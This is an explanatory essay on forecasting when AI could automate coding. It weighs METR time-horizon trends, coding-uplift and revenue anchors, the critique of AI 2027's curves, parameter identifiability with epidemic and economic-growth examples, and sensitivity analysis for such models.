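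The last part of the critique applies to any forecast of this kind. Two different three-parameter curves fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves, each with a plausible argument for giving some of the data more weight, and endorsed none of them.

| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
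|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Pace of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Both curves that gave mid-2026 have missed it.

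### The reply and the evidence since

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, and the group paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors. They agreed that the public graph did not represent the model's typical output and that the write-up should have been clearer about the other two discrepancies. They also withdrew an argument for the superexponential curve that relied on the shrinking delay between training an AI and releasing it. The shrinking delay makes recent progress look faster than it was, so it is evidence against the curve.

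Lifland and his colleagues kept their main forecast that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland argued that a forecaster has to model important effects even without data on them, and may use judgment to adjust a fitted result. He had a good case on RE-Bench, because titotal's fit had scores levelling off almost immediately at around 0.5, although METR's reference solutions already score 1.0. He conceded that the choice of superexponential function was fairly arbitrary and that the model's many free parameters were a reason to distrust the forecast. Even without superexponential growth, he put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%, compared with roughly 25–40% in the updated models.

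Lifland argued on conceptual grounds that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from 1-day tasks to 10-day tasks, because long projects need few skills that shorter ones don't. titotal doubted this for AI, since far more tutorials and worked examples exist for short tasks. Cotra (2026) later gave Lifland some support in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, pointing out that teams routinely divide a month-long project among several people but can't usefully do the same with an hour of debugging. Most year-long software projects may therefore be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each.

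There is also direct evidence that some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty is similarly flat across some range of week-long tasks, the horizon will rise quickly when AI reaches that range, whereas a steep increase in difficulty would slow its growth. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the present relationship to hold for longer tasks.

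The forecasts have had a mixed record. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a commenter noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while AI 2027's superexponential line showed 4 hours by the end of 2025. This was evidence against the graph, but titotal had already shown that the graph did not come from the model. In August 2026, Lifland wrote that his personal median of 2030 for the superhuman coder now looked better than his old model's December 2028.

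But the doubling time has shortened since 2024, which does not fit an exponential at METR's long-run rate. It fits either a superexponential curve or a switch to a faster exponential. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four models fit METR's current data almost equally well but give very different forecasts. The choice of curve remains a judgment, and it can move the AIFM's dates by years.

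### Choosing a horizon for the Automated Coder

The required horizon is also a judgment, and the AI Futures Project concedes that perhaps no finite value corresponds to the AC. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and people attempt them without knowing the project. METR compares them to work for a new hire. An AI could pass such tasks at any length and still be unable to replace engineers who work with vague goals and a large existing codebase. A forecaster can allow for this by requiring a much longer horizon than real projects seem to need, as Lifland did by choosing 10 years.

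In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project revised two of the inputs:

- **Present doubling time.** It fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. METR had enlarged its task suite, and the new suite showed a faster trend. Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had also stayed on the fast path that began in 2024.
- **Required 80% horizon.** Kokotajlo cut it from 3 years to 1 because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

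Lifland's median for the AC moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, a shift similar to Kokotajlo's. The change in doubling time was based on new measurements, although the forecasters still had to decide how far back to look, whereas the cut in the requirement was based on Kokotajlo's impression of one AI. At 4 months per doubling, that cut brings the date forward by about 6 months. It also partly double-counts the evidence, since a strong new AI both shortens the estimated doubling time and lowers the requirement.

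Cotra's argument about dividing up projects gives a better reason for a lower requirement. If it holds completely, AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months of skilled work. A modeller could therefore defend any requirement from 80 hours to 10 years. That 250-fold range is eight doublings, or nearly three years at the current pace.

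### How far the measurements could be off

METR's numbers are least certain for long tasks, where forecasters now need them. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks in its suite estimated to take humans 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31, but only 5 of the 31 have measured human times. METR relies on expert estimates or test runs for the rest. Across the whole suite, 29% of the human times are such estimates.

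Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 4 months per doubling, that interval spans more than a year of progress. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours, so few tasks were left to separate it from stronger successors. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Fitting errors also affect measured horizons. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method in March 2026, recent horizons fell by up to 20%. The 80% horizon, which the AIFM relies on, is less reliable than it looks. METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit long and short tasks separately. As a result, an AI that improves on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that the 80% horizons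 are about ten times too long.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined another weakness. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it usually rests on a few successful attempts and sometimes on an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation:

- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.
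- The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task at which people often fail is harder than the successful times suggest.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If every human time is too low by the same factor, every AI's horizon is too low by that factor too, and the slope of the trend does not change. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for the most likely such error, which is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and the true trend is faster than the measured one. METR would have to release more data to settle this.

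### Horizons on real work

A stronger objection is that benchmarks differ from workplace use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon on the *AI 2027* trajectory was more than 110 times as long as either company's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did.

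Naam used estimated horizons instead of METR's measurements on the benchmark side of this comparison. The estimates were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. If METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long, that error could also account for much of the 33-fold gap.

The direction of the gap is well supported, though. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on tasks with automatic checks remained exponential. But when AI systems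 designed new evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The gap may be closing, since METR rated Opus 5.5 borderline above the bar on evaluation design, where AI had been clearly below it a year earlier.

A fixed ratio between benchmark and workplace horizons would cause only a limited error in a forecast. The ratio equals about five doublings, or 20 months at the current pace, and forecasters who require a horizon of a year or more have already allowed for some of it. Adding the full 20 months to their dates would count the difficulty of real work twice. Slower growth on real work would be more serious, because the gap would widen every month and no fixed allowance could cover it. Naam's evidence for slower growth covers only four months at one company.

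The table converts these disputes into time, assuming exponential growth. The direction of each shift depends on which side is right.

| Disputed quantity | Factor | At 4 months per doubling | At 5.5 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting failed human attempts | 1.28–1.47 | 1–2 months | 2–3 months |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 | 5 months | 7 months |
| Required horizon of 3 years or 1 year | 3 | 6 months | 9 months |
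| Overstated 80% horizons | 10 | 13 months | 18 months |
| Required horizon of 1 year or 80 hours | 25 | 19 months | 26 months |
| METR-style and OpenAI internal horizons | 33 | 20 months | 28 months |

Some critics think METR's measure understates progress. People also fail more often on long tasks, so requiring the same success rate at every length is a stricter test than matching human performance. In *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, horizons measured relative to human success rates grow faster than METR's and reach human level during 2026. The result is sensitive to the human data, which contain few long tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any of these curves can show how fast AI is improving, because no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. Growth that is exponential in human working hours may be linear, or faster than exponential,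 in whatever quantity determines whether a company can do without its engineers.

### Coding uplift and revenue as anchors

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added an anchor closer to that quantity. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at the AC. Together these inputs put the AC in the first half of 2028.

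In the full AIFM, the uplift anchor works through the equations that combine human programmers and AI. To fix those equations, the modeller needs the present uplift, the spread of coding tasks from easy to hard, and the capability at which AI can do all of them. With the time-horizon anchor, the modeller takes that capability from METR's trend. With the uplift anchor, the modeller supplies the present growth rate of uplift instead, and the model calculates when AI can do all coding tasks. The forecasters give the uplift anchor the most weight because they have a clearer idea of the uplift at the AC than of the time horizon, and because the curve's shape matters less.

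The data on present uplift are poor. A METR experiment found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because programmers who valued AI highly were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Kokotajlo's 2 is a compromise, but it is low if a METR study from November is right that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, because coding is only part of research and its uplift should be larger than the overall effect.

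The forecasters based their estimate of uplift's growth rate on two Anthropic surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold and doubled about every 2 months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the AI in the second survey, was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months out of respect for colleagues who sensed slower growth. The forecasters note that employees probably exaggerate, but that a constant exaggeration would not change the doubling time. That is true only if employees overstate uplift minus 1 by a constant factor.

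The surveys also differ in whom they asked and how they summarized the answers. The 1.25 was the median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 was a geometric mean. Small errors in the 1.25 matter a great deal because it is close to 1. If it had been 1.5, the uncorrected doubling time would have been 2.7 months instead of 2.

One reader of the update asked why a speed-up of any size would mean that a company could dismiss its engineers. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people did the rest, uplift would be exactly 20, Kokotajlo's value for the AC, yet the company would still need those people. The AIFM's developers deal with this by assuming that AI can eventually do every coding task. The uplift trend gives no evidence for that assumption or about how long AI will take to automate the last few percent.

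The revenue anchor uses the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, or roughly a year of progress at the current rate. The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they expect at the AC. Accountants measure revenue more reliably than employees estimate their own speed, and customers pay for work that has some value to them. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. It includes money from uses unrelated to programming, and it can rise when a developer takes customers from its rivals. The forecasters expect growth to slow, so they use 5- to 7-fold a year instead of Anthropic's recent tenfold. No one has observed the revenue of a company with an AC, so the revenue level at which the extrapolation ends is again a guess.

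### Testing the agreement between the anchors

The three anchors gave similar dates for the AC. The AI Futures Project called this surprising and somewhat encouraging, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates. The group admitted that it might still have favoured inputs that fitted its existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

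All three methods share the AIFM's projection of effective compute. If investment in chips slows or software progress stalls, all three dates slip, so their agreement is not evidence that the projection is right. Anthropic also supplies much of the evidence. Its staff answered the uplift surveys, its sales shaped the revenue trend, and its Opus 4.6 helped shorten the horizon doubling time, so an unusually good year for Anthropic would make progress look faster on all three anchors.

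The same few people also adjusted the inputs. Kokotajlo used 5 months for uplift, which is slower than the corrected survey figure of 3.5, and the assumed revenue growth of 5- to 7-fold is slower than the recorded tenfold. At the recorded rates, the remaining time would be about 30% shorter on the uplift anchor and 15–30% shorter on the revenue anchor. Both adjustments may be sensible, but the dates stayed close partly because the forecasters slowed both trends by a similar amount. The time-horizon date would have been about six months later if Kokotajlo had kept the 3-year requirement he used until the spring.

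The anchors' errors are partly independent. Unrealistically tidy tasks would inflate METR's horizons but not revenue, and employees who exaggerate cannot affect METR's automatic scoring. The agreement is therefore decent evidence that AI coding is improving fast and that this is not an artefact of one benchmark. It is much weaker evidence about when AI could replace engineers. If AI keeps improving at well-defined programming but remains poor at judging what to build, horizons, uplift and revenue could all stay on trend for years while companies continue to need engineers. Brendan Halstead, the group's third forecaster, raised a related worry that weak judgment already limits uplift, and that uplift's growth could slow if judgment improves more slowly than technical skill.

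A stronger test would give each anchor to a different forecaster, who would set the growth rate and the end point without seeing the other two results. Each forecaster should also give a range of plausible dates. Three medians within a few months of each other are weak evidence of agreement if changing the required horizon alone can move one of them by nearly three years.

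## Checking whether the data can determine the parameters

Several rival curves fit METR's time-horizon data about equally well. Likewise, two sets of parameter values in a single equation may fit past data equally well and still produce very different takeoffs. The fitted values alone don't reveal this, because a fitting program returns a best set whether or not many others fit just as well.

### Structural and practical identifiability

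A parameter is identifiable if data could single out one value for it. *Identifiability investigation of within-host models of acute virus infection* distinguishes two forms of identifiability. **Structural identifiability** means that unlimited, error-free data would determine the value. Without it, more data of the same kind cannot help. **Practical identifiability** means that the data researchers actually have, with gaps and measurement errors, determine the value accurately.

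In the standard equation, the growth rate of software efficiency after full automation is A · k^λ · S^(λ−β). The constants A and k appear only as the product A · k^λ, so even a perfect record of S could not determine them separately. This structural non-identifiability does not affect the forecast, which depends on A and k only through that product.

The usual check is the *profile likelihood*. The modeller fixes one parameter at some value, refits all the others, and records how far the best fit misses the data. Repeating this for many values of the fixed parameter gives a curve:

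profile(θ) = smallest misfit achievable with θ fixed and all other parameters free

If the curve rises clearly on both sides of a minimum, the data determine θ. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* treats a flat curve as a sign of a structural problem and a shallow one as a sign of a practical problem. Modellers choose the cutoff for "shallow", often using a 95% confidence bound. *An in-silico analysis of experimental designs to study ventricular function* classes a curve that is flat on only one side as a practical problem that more data might solve.

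Refitting the other parameters is essential. Changing β while holding λ fixed worsens the fit and makes β look well determined, even when a matching change in λ would fully restore the fit. Forecasters who set their parameters by hand can run a similar check by changing one parameter, adjusting the others until the model matches the chosen facts again, and recording how far the forecast has moved.

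### Two takeoffs with the same past

Suppose research effort has doubled steadily every 7.2 months and software efficiency every 6 months. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort gives returns to research of r = 1.2. Steady growth requires only that λ be 1.2 times β, so refitting gives λ = 0.96 if the modeller fixes β at 0.8, and λ = 0.36 if the modeller fixes it at 0.3. With A adjusted to match today's growth rate, both versions pass through every past data point, so the profile for β is flat.

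The two versions diverge once AI does the research. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), and λ−β equals β(r−1), which is 0.16 in one version and 0.06 in the other. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−0.16) or 2^(−0.06) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling after automation is assumed to take six months. The table then shows the effect of automation also raising research effort tenfold at the start.

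| | β = 0.8, λ = 0.96 | β = 0.3, λ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Past doubling time of software | 6 months | 6 months |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.895 | 0.959 |
| Time to unlimited growth, in first-doubling times | 9.5 | 24.5 |
| Time to unlimited growth | 57 months | 147 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 38 months | 50 months |
| Speed-up from a tenfold jump in research effort | 9.1 | 2.3 |
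| Time to unlimited growth after the jump | 6 months | 64 months |
| Time for ten doublings after the jump | 4 months | 22 months |

Without the jump in research labour, the two versions differ by a factor of 2.6 in the time to unlimited growth. This overstates the practical difference, because software will reach some limit first, and the time for a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) differs by only a third. With the jump, the versions differ about fivefold in the time for ten doublings and tenfold in the time to unlimited growth, because the jump's effect depends directly on λ. Uncertainty about λ therefore matters less to a forecaster who expects automation to arrive gradually than to one who expects a sudden increase in research labour.

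Steady growth does not fully determine r either. If the modeller fixes r at 1.5, the model predicts that software would have settled into doubling every 4.8 months, and the fit gets worse. But if λ and β are both close to zero, research effort hardly matters and software grows at a constant rate whatever their ratio, so any value of r fits the record.

This problem appears in real data. To test their estimate for the United States economy, Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times on resampled data, and λ came out negative in six of the fits. The central estimate of r was 0.25, and its standard error was 17.4 with those six fits included and 0.056 without them.

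### Inputs and outputs that rise together

Real records are never perfectly steady, and their irregularities give some information about λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that n observations are worth only n(1−c²) independent ones for telling the two exponents apart, where c is the correlation between the logarithms of research input and output. In the American data c is 0.974, so the 67 years from 1948 to 2014 count as about three. At that correlation, it would take almost six centuries to collect the equivalent of 30 independent years.

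The fitted exponents for the American economy are therefore imprecise. β is 5.42 with a standard error of 2.5, and λ is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.8. For the chess program Stockfish, the number of tests per day rose much less evenly, so it was less correlated with efficiency. The fit gave β = 0.48 and λ = 0.39, with standard errors of only 0.07 and 0.08.

AI research looks more like the first case. The table shows how much the single growth rate for computer vision narrowed Erdil and colleagues' 90% intervals.

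| Parameter | Before the data | After the data | Top of final interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.08–12.7 | 0.22–4.05 | 18 |
| λ | 0.08–12.7 | 0.29–6.02 | 21 |
| r | 0.03–37.5 | 0.82–2.42 | 3 |

The data narrowed the range of plausible values for r far more than for either exponent. With r held at its median of 1.44, moving β from the bottom to the top of its interval shortens the time to unlimited growth from about 15 first-doubling times to 1.4. Forecasters who quote the r of computer vision as a guide to takeoff speed leave out most of the uncertainty.

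### Forecasting epidemics from early cases

Epidemiologists face a similar problem under more time pressure, but they can check their forecasts within months. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to Spain's official COVID-19 counts up to 29 March 2020. They took the standard model, in which susceptible people become infected and then recover or die, and added a group confined at home, which people enter at a rate q and leave at a rate p. The epidemic comes under control only if R₀ × p/(p+q) is below 1, where R₀ is the basic reproduction number, the number of people each case infects at the start.

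The curve of active cases bends downwards after a lockdown whether or not the lockdown passes that threshold. The model fitted the data up to 29 March well, but only 26% of the parameter values compatible with those data led to a peak. In the other 74%, the epidemic slowed down and then continued to grow exponentially. The peak around 18 April does not by itself make this a bad forecast, because Spain closed non-essential businesses on 30 March, after the last data in the fit. But officials could not have determined from the early counts whether the existing lockdown was enough. Even with data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, the date at which cases would fall below 1,000 remained uncertain by about three months.

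Castro and colleagues then ruled out bad data as an explanation. They generated noise-free case counts from their own model, with parameter values that keep the epidemic growing, and fitted the model to the growth phase. The forecasts still varied widely, and the fit gave a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control. A complete, exact curve would determine the rates in this model, but during the growth phase many combinations of rates produce nearly the same curve. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the forecast.

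The threshold at r = 1 could cause the same trouble early in a takeoff. Automation raises research effort at first whether r is above or below 1. With β = 0.8, the fourth doubling of software efficiency would take 9% longer than the first if r were 0.95, and 8% less time if r were 1.05. Current measurements of software efficiency are far too rough to detect this difference, so observers might see several rapid doublings without knowing whether the acceleration would continue.

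### Intervals that are too narrow

An imprecise estimate does less damage if its error bars reflect the real uncertainty. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, studied a common practice that makes error bars misleading. During the West African Ebola epidemic, many groups fitted smooth, deterministic curves to the cumulative number of cases. To test this practice, King and colleagues simulated 39-week outbreaks with random variation in transmission and a known reproduction number, 500 at each of three levels of measurement noise. They then fitted a deterministic model separately to the weekly and cumulative counts.

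Both methods got the reproduction number about right on average. But with cumulative counts, the 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. King and colleagues give three reasons:

- **Errors carry over.** A miscounted week affects every later total, while the fitting method assumes that each error is independent of the others.
- **Totals look smooth.** Adding up the cases hides the noise, so the model appears to fit very closely.
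- **Deterministic curves leave out chance.** Random events in the outbreak itself make the real future less certain with every week, and a fixed curve cannot show this.

King and colleagues next fitted a model with random transmission to the weekly reports from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and the forecast intervals became much wider. The random model also let them test whether the equations suited the outbreak. Successive weekly reports from Guinea and Liberia were much more alike than those in nearly all of 500 simulated outbreaks, so the fitted model was missing something. It assumed that everyone in a country mixed evenly, but cases were appearing in scattered local hotspots.

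Takeoff modellers also use running totals. Davidson's estimate for hardware relates chip efficiency to cumulative research spending, so an error in one year's spending carries into every later total. A modeller who fits a line to such totals and reports its standard error will be overconfident, for the first reason King and colleagues give. Erdil and colleagues avoid this in their maximum likelihood fits by modelling each change from the previous observation and including random shocks.

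Even careful estimates can disagree when the data don't determine the parameters. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of 66 publications, found that studies using the same sources at about the same time reported different reproduction numbers. It suggests that weak identifiability may explain part of this, since models with different values for the other parameters can fit equally well. Weak identifiability may also explain part of the spread in published estimates of r, along with real differences between fields.

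### Roodman's fit to 12,000 years of output

A longer record might seem to be the answer. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model of accelerating growth to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In simplified form, the equation is

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s reflects investment and δ is depreciation. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and output can reach infinity on a finite date. The idea is old. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation without random shocks to world population in 1960 and arrived at infinity on 13 November 2026.

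Roodman treated history as one path among many that chance could have produced. For each date, he calculated how probable the observed output was given the previous observation, and he chose the parameters that made the whole sequence most probable. He gave the oldest estimates about a third of the weight of modern ones. After 1950 he used one observation per decade, because short-run fluctuations in annual data could bias the estimate of B downwards.

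By the usual standards, the data determine B well. The estimate was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, half of the model's possible futures reach infinity by 2047, a date with a standard error of 8 years. Other samples gave median dates from 2041 to 2060. Roodman also scaled the whole series up or down in proportion to its uncertainty. This changed the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7 but moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050.

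Yet growth since 1960 has fallen further and further below the model's predictions. Roodman checked where each observation fell in the range the model predicted from the one before. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were increasingly high in that range, and those after 1960 were each lower than the last. Random shocks should not produce such long runs of high or low observations. He found the same pattern when he fitted the model only to data from before each observation.

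The likely cause is that the equation has only one variable. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Because output and population rose together, the old data could not show whether the acceleration depended on output or population. The link broke after 1960, as world fertility fell from about 5 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s while output continued to rise. Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the most plausible growth models have diminishing returns to research and need a growing population to sustain even exponential growth. Steady growth since 1880 is unsurprising under such models, but they would still produce accelerating growth if higher output again led to more people.

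Takeoff models assume that AI systems will take the role of those additional people. Roodman's fit is therefore some evidence that such a loop accelerated growth while it existed. It is poor evidence for the 2047 date, because the loop has been broken for more than half a century and the model cannot represent that.

### Remedies

The most direct way to estimate a parameter that the existing data don't determine is to look for periods when inputs changed abruptly. In the two versions of the r = 1.2 example, a sudden doubling of research effort would speed up software progress by 95% if λ is 0.96 and by 28% if it is 0.36. A freeze on effort would also distinguish the two versions, since each software doubling would take 1.74 times as long as the last if β is 0.8 and 1.23 times as long if β is 0.3. A company that lost a large part of its staff or compute within a few months would be a useful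 case.

Such episodes need careful interpretation because companies may expand research when they see promising ideas, the same problem Erdil and colleagues had with chess. New researchers also take time to become productive, so a short observation period would make λ look too small.

Experiments avoid the first difficulty because the experimenter chooses the inputs. Randomly assigning compute budgets, as Ho and Whitfill propose, would measure how strongly progress responds to compute. After adjusting for compute's share of research effort, a modeller could work out λ, and then β from λ/r.

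Where neither is possible, outside knowledge can narrow the range through an informative prior, a probability distribution that the modeller sets before using the data. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* gives an example from the Zika outbreak in Brazil. Case counts alone could not determine the turning point, but mosquitoes become scarce from May, so the turning point probably came before then. Fixing it at an assumed date stabilised forecasts of the outbreak's final size, which were most accurate when that date was close to the true one.

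Good priors for research exponents are harder to find. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates from patents and national economies, including values from 0.10 to 0.85 for one exponent of its research equation and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the other. Erdil and colleagues also warn against choosing a prior to suit data one has already seen, because this counts the same evidence twice. Fixing λ at 1, as Bloom and colleagues did, is equivalent to using a prior with no uncertainty. At r = 1.2, this gives unlimited growth after about 9 times the length of the first doubling, close to the faster of the two versions.

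The remaining option is to report only what the data determine. The ratio r is enough to tell whether software progress would accelerate, as long as research effort rises in proportion to S. To address how fast, the forecaster can give a takeoff length for each of several values of β and say that the record does not favour any of them.

If a modeller running a simulation draws λ and β independently from the computer vision intervals, some draws will imply an r of 0.07 and others an r of 27, although the data restrict r to roughly 0.8–2.4. Drawing r and β and then calculating λ as r · β preserves this restriction while leaving λ and β individually uncertain.

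## Running a sensitivity analysis

Once each input has a range, a modeller can measure how much the forecast changes as the inputs vary within those ranges. Modellers usually vary one input at a time, then sample all of them together, and then estimate how much each input contributes to the resulting uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's coding uplift calculation is simple enough to analyse this way by hand.

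### One input at a time

The calculation extrapolates uplift minus 1 until it reaches the level expected at the Automated Coder (AC). With steady exponential growth, the time this takes is

T = D · log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

where U₀ is uplift today, U₁ is uplift at the AC, and D is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. With Kokotajlo's medians, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings, and at 5 months each the AC is 21 months away. The table changes one input and leaves the other two at his medians.

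| Input changed | New value | Source of the value | Months to the AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | Anthropic staff surveys, adjusted | 15 |
| Uplift today | 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |
| Uplift today | 1.2 | Top of METR's experimental range | 33 |
| Uplift today | 1.04 | Bottom of METR's experimental range | 44 |
| Uplift at the AC | 32 | Median in the full AIFM | 25 |

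Kokotajlo chose a target of 20 instead of the full model's 32 because the full model leaves out the possibility that AI does coding tasks less efficiently than people. This choice has little effect because the forecast depends on the target's logarithm, so doubling the target adds only about one doubling time. Today's uplift matters more because it is close to 1. Lowering it from 1.2 to 1.04 adds nearly a year.

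The procedure is easy to run and explain, but it only covers cases close to the central values. Cutting the doubling time to 3.6 months saves 6 months if uplift today is 2, and 9 months if it is 1.2. The effect of one input therefore depends on the value of another. Modellers call this an interaction, and a table like this can't show it.

Varying one input at a time misses interactions between inputs, which matter most near a threshold. Under Cobb–Douglas with fixed chips, software progress accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's weight in research exceeds 1. Suppose the central values are r = 1.5 and a weight of 0.5, which give 0.75, and the highest plausible values are 1.9 and 0.65. Raising r alone gives 0.95 and raising the weight alone gives 0.98, so a modeller who varies one input at a time would report that no plausible value leads to acceleration. Raising both gives 1.24, which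 is above the threshold.

### All inputs together

A Monte Carlo analysis draws a random value for every input, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a probability distribution for the forecast. For the uplift calculation, suppose a modeller draws the doubling time uniformly from 3 to 7 months, and draws uplift today from 1.2 to 4 and uplift at the AC from 10 to 40, both uniformly in the logarithm of uplift minus 1. If the three inputs are independent, the average time to the AC is 23 months, with a standard deviation of 8.5 months. The most extreme combinations give 5 and 53 months, but few draws come near them.

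Independence is a strong assumption here, because a higher estimate of uplift today also implies that uplift has grown faster, and both bring the AC forward. Anthropic's first survey, seven months before its second, put uplift at 1.25. If uplift was really 4 at the second survey, uplift minus 1 doubled about every 2 months and the AC is about 5 months away. If it was 2, the doubling time is 3.5 months and the AC is 15 months away. If it was 1.5, the doubling time is 7 months and the AC is 37 months away.

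Drawing the inputs independently often pairs high uplift with slow growth, and their effects partly cancel. If the logarithm of (uplift − 1) has a correlation of −0.7 with the doubling time, the standard deviation rises from 8.5 to about 10.7 months, although no single input is more uncertain. Davidson's correlations between spending on chips and spending on software research widen the FTM's results in the same way.

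Monte Carlo analysis shows how wide the forecast is but not which input makes it wide. A quick way to find out is to calculate the correlation between each input and the output across the runs. This works if the inputs are independent. If they are correlated, an input with no effect on the output can still correlate strongly with it because it varies with one that does affect it.

### Sobol indices

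The mathematician Ilya Sobol gave his name to a more exact way of dividing up the uncertainty. The *first-order index* of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the model's output. E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when Xᵢ has a particular value and all the other inputs vary. If this average changes a lot as Xᵢ changes, the index is high. The index for the interaction of two inputs is

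Sᵢⱼ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ]) / Var(Y) − Sᵢ − Sⱼ

Larger groups of inputs have indices of the same kind, and if the inputs are independent, all the indices add up to 1. The *total index* of an input is its first-order index plus the indices of every interaction that involves it. An input with a total index near zero can safely be fixed at one value.

The indices for the uplift calculation can be calculated exactly. The last column shows how they would change if a better study narrowed the estimate of uplift today to between 1.5 and 2.5.

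| Input | First-order index | Total index | First-order index, narrower range for uplift today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 39% | 42% | 63% |
| Uplift today | 44% | 47% | 13% |
| Uplift at the AC | 13% | 14% | 22% |

A first-order index of 44% means that learning the exact value of today's uplift would remove, on average, 44% of the variance, reducing the standard deviation from 8.5 to about 6.3 months. Similarly, Tadepalli finds that learning the exact elasticity of substitution would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion. Forecasters can use such numbers to decide what to measure next.

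For larger models, a computer has to estimate the indices. A common method starts with two separate tables of random draws, A and B, with one row per run and one column per input. For each input, the modeller copies A and replaces that input's column with the one from B. Comparing the copy's results with those of A and B isolates the input's effect. The method takes N × (d + 2) runs for d inputs and N rows. For the AIFM's 33 parameters and 1,000 rows, that is 35,000 runs, or about ten hours at one second each.

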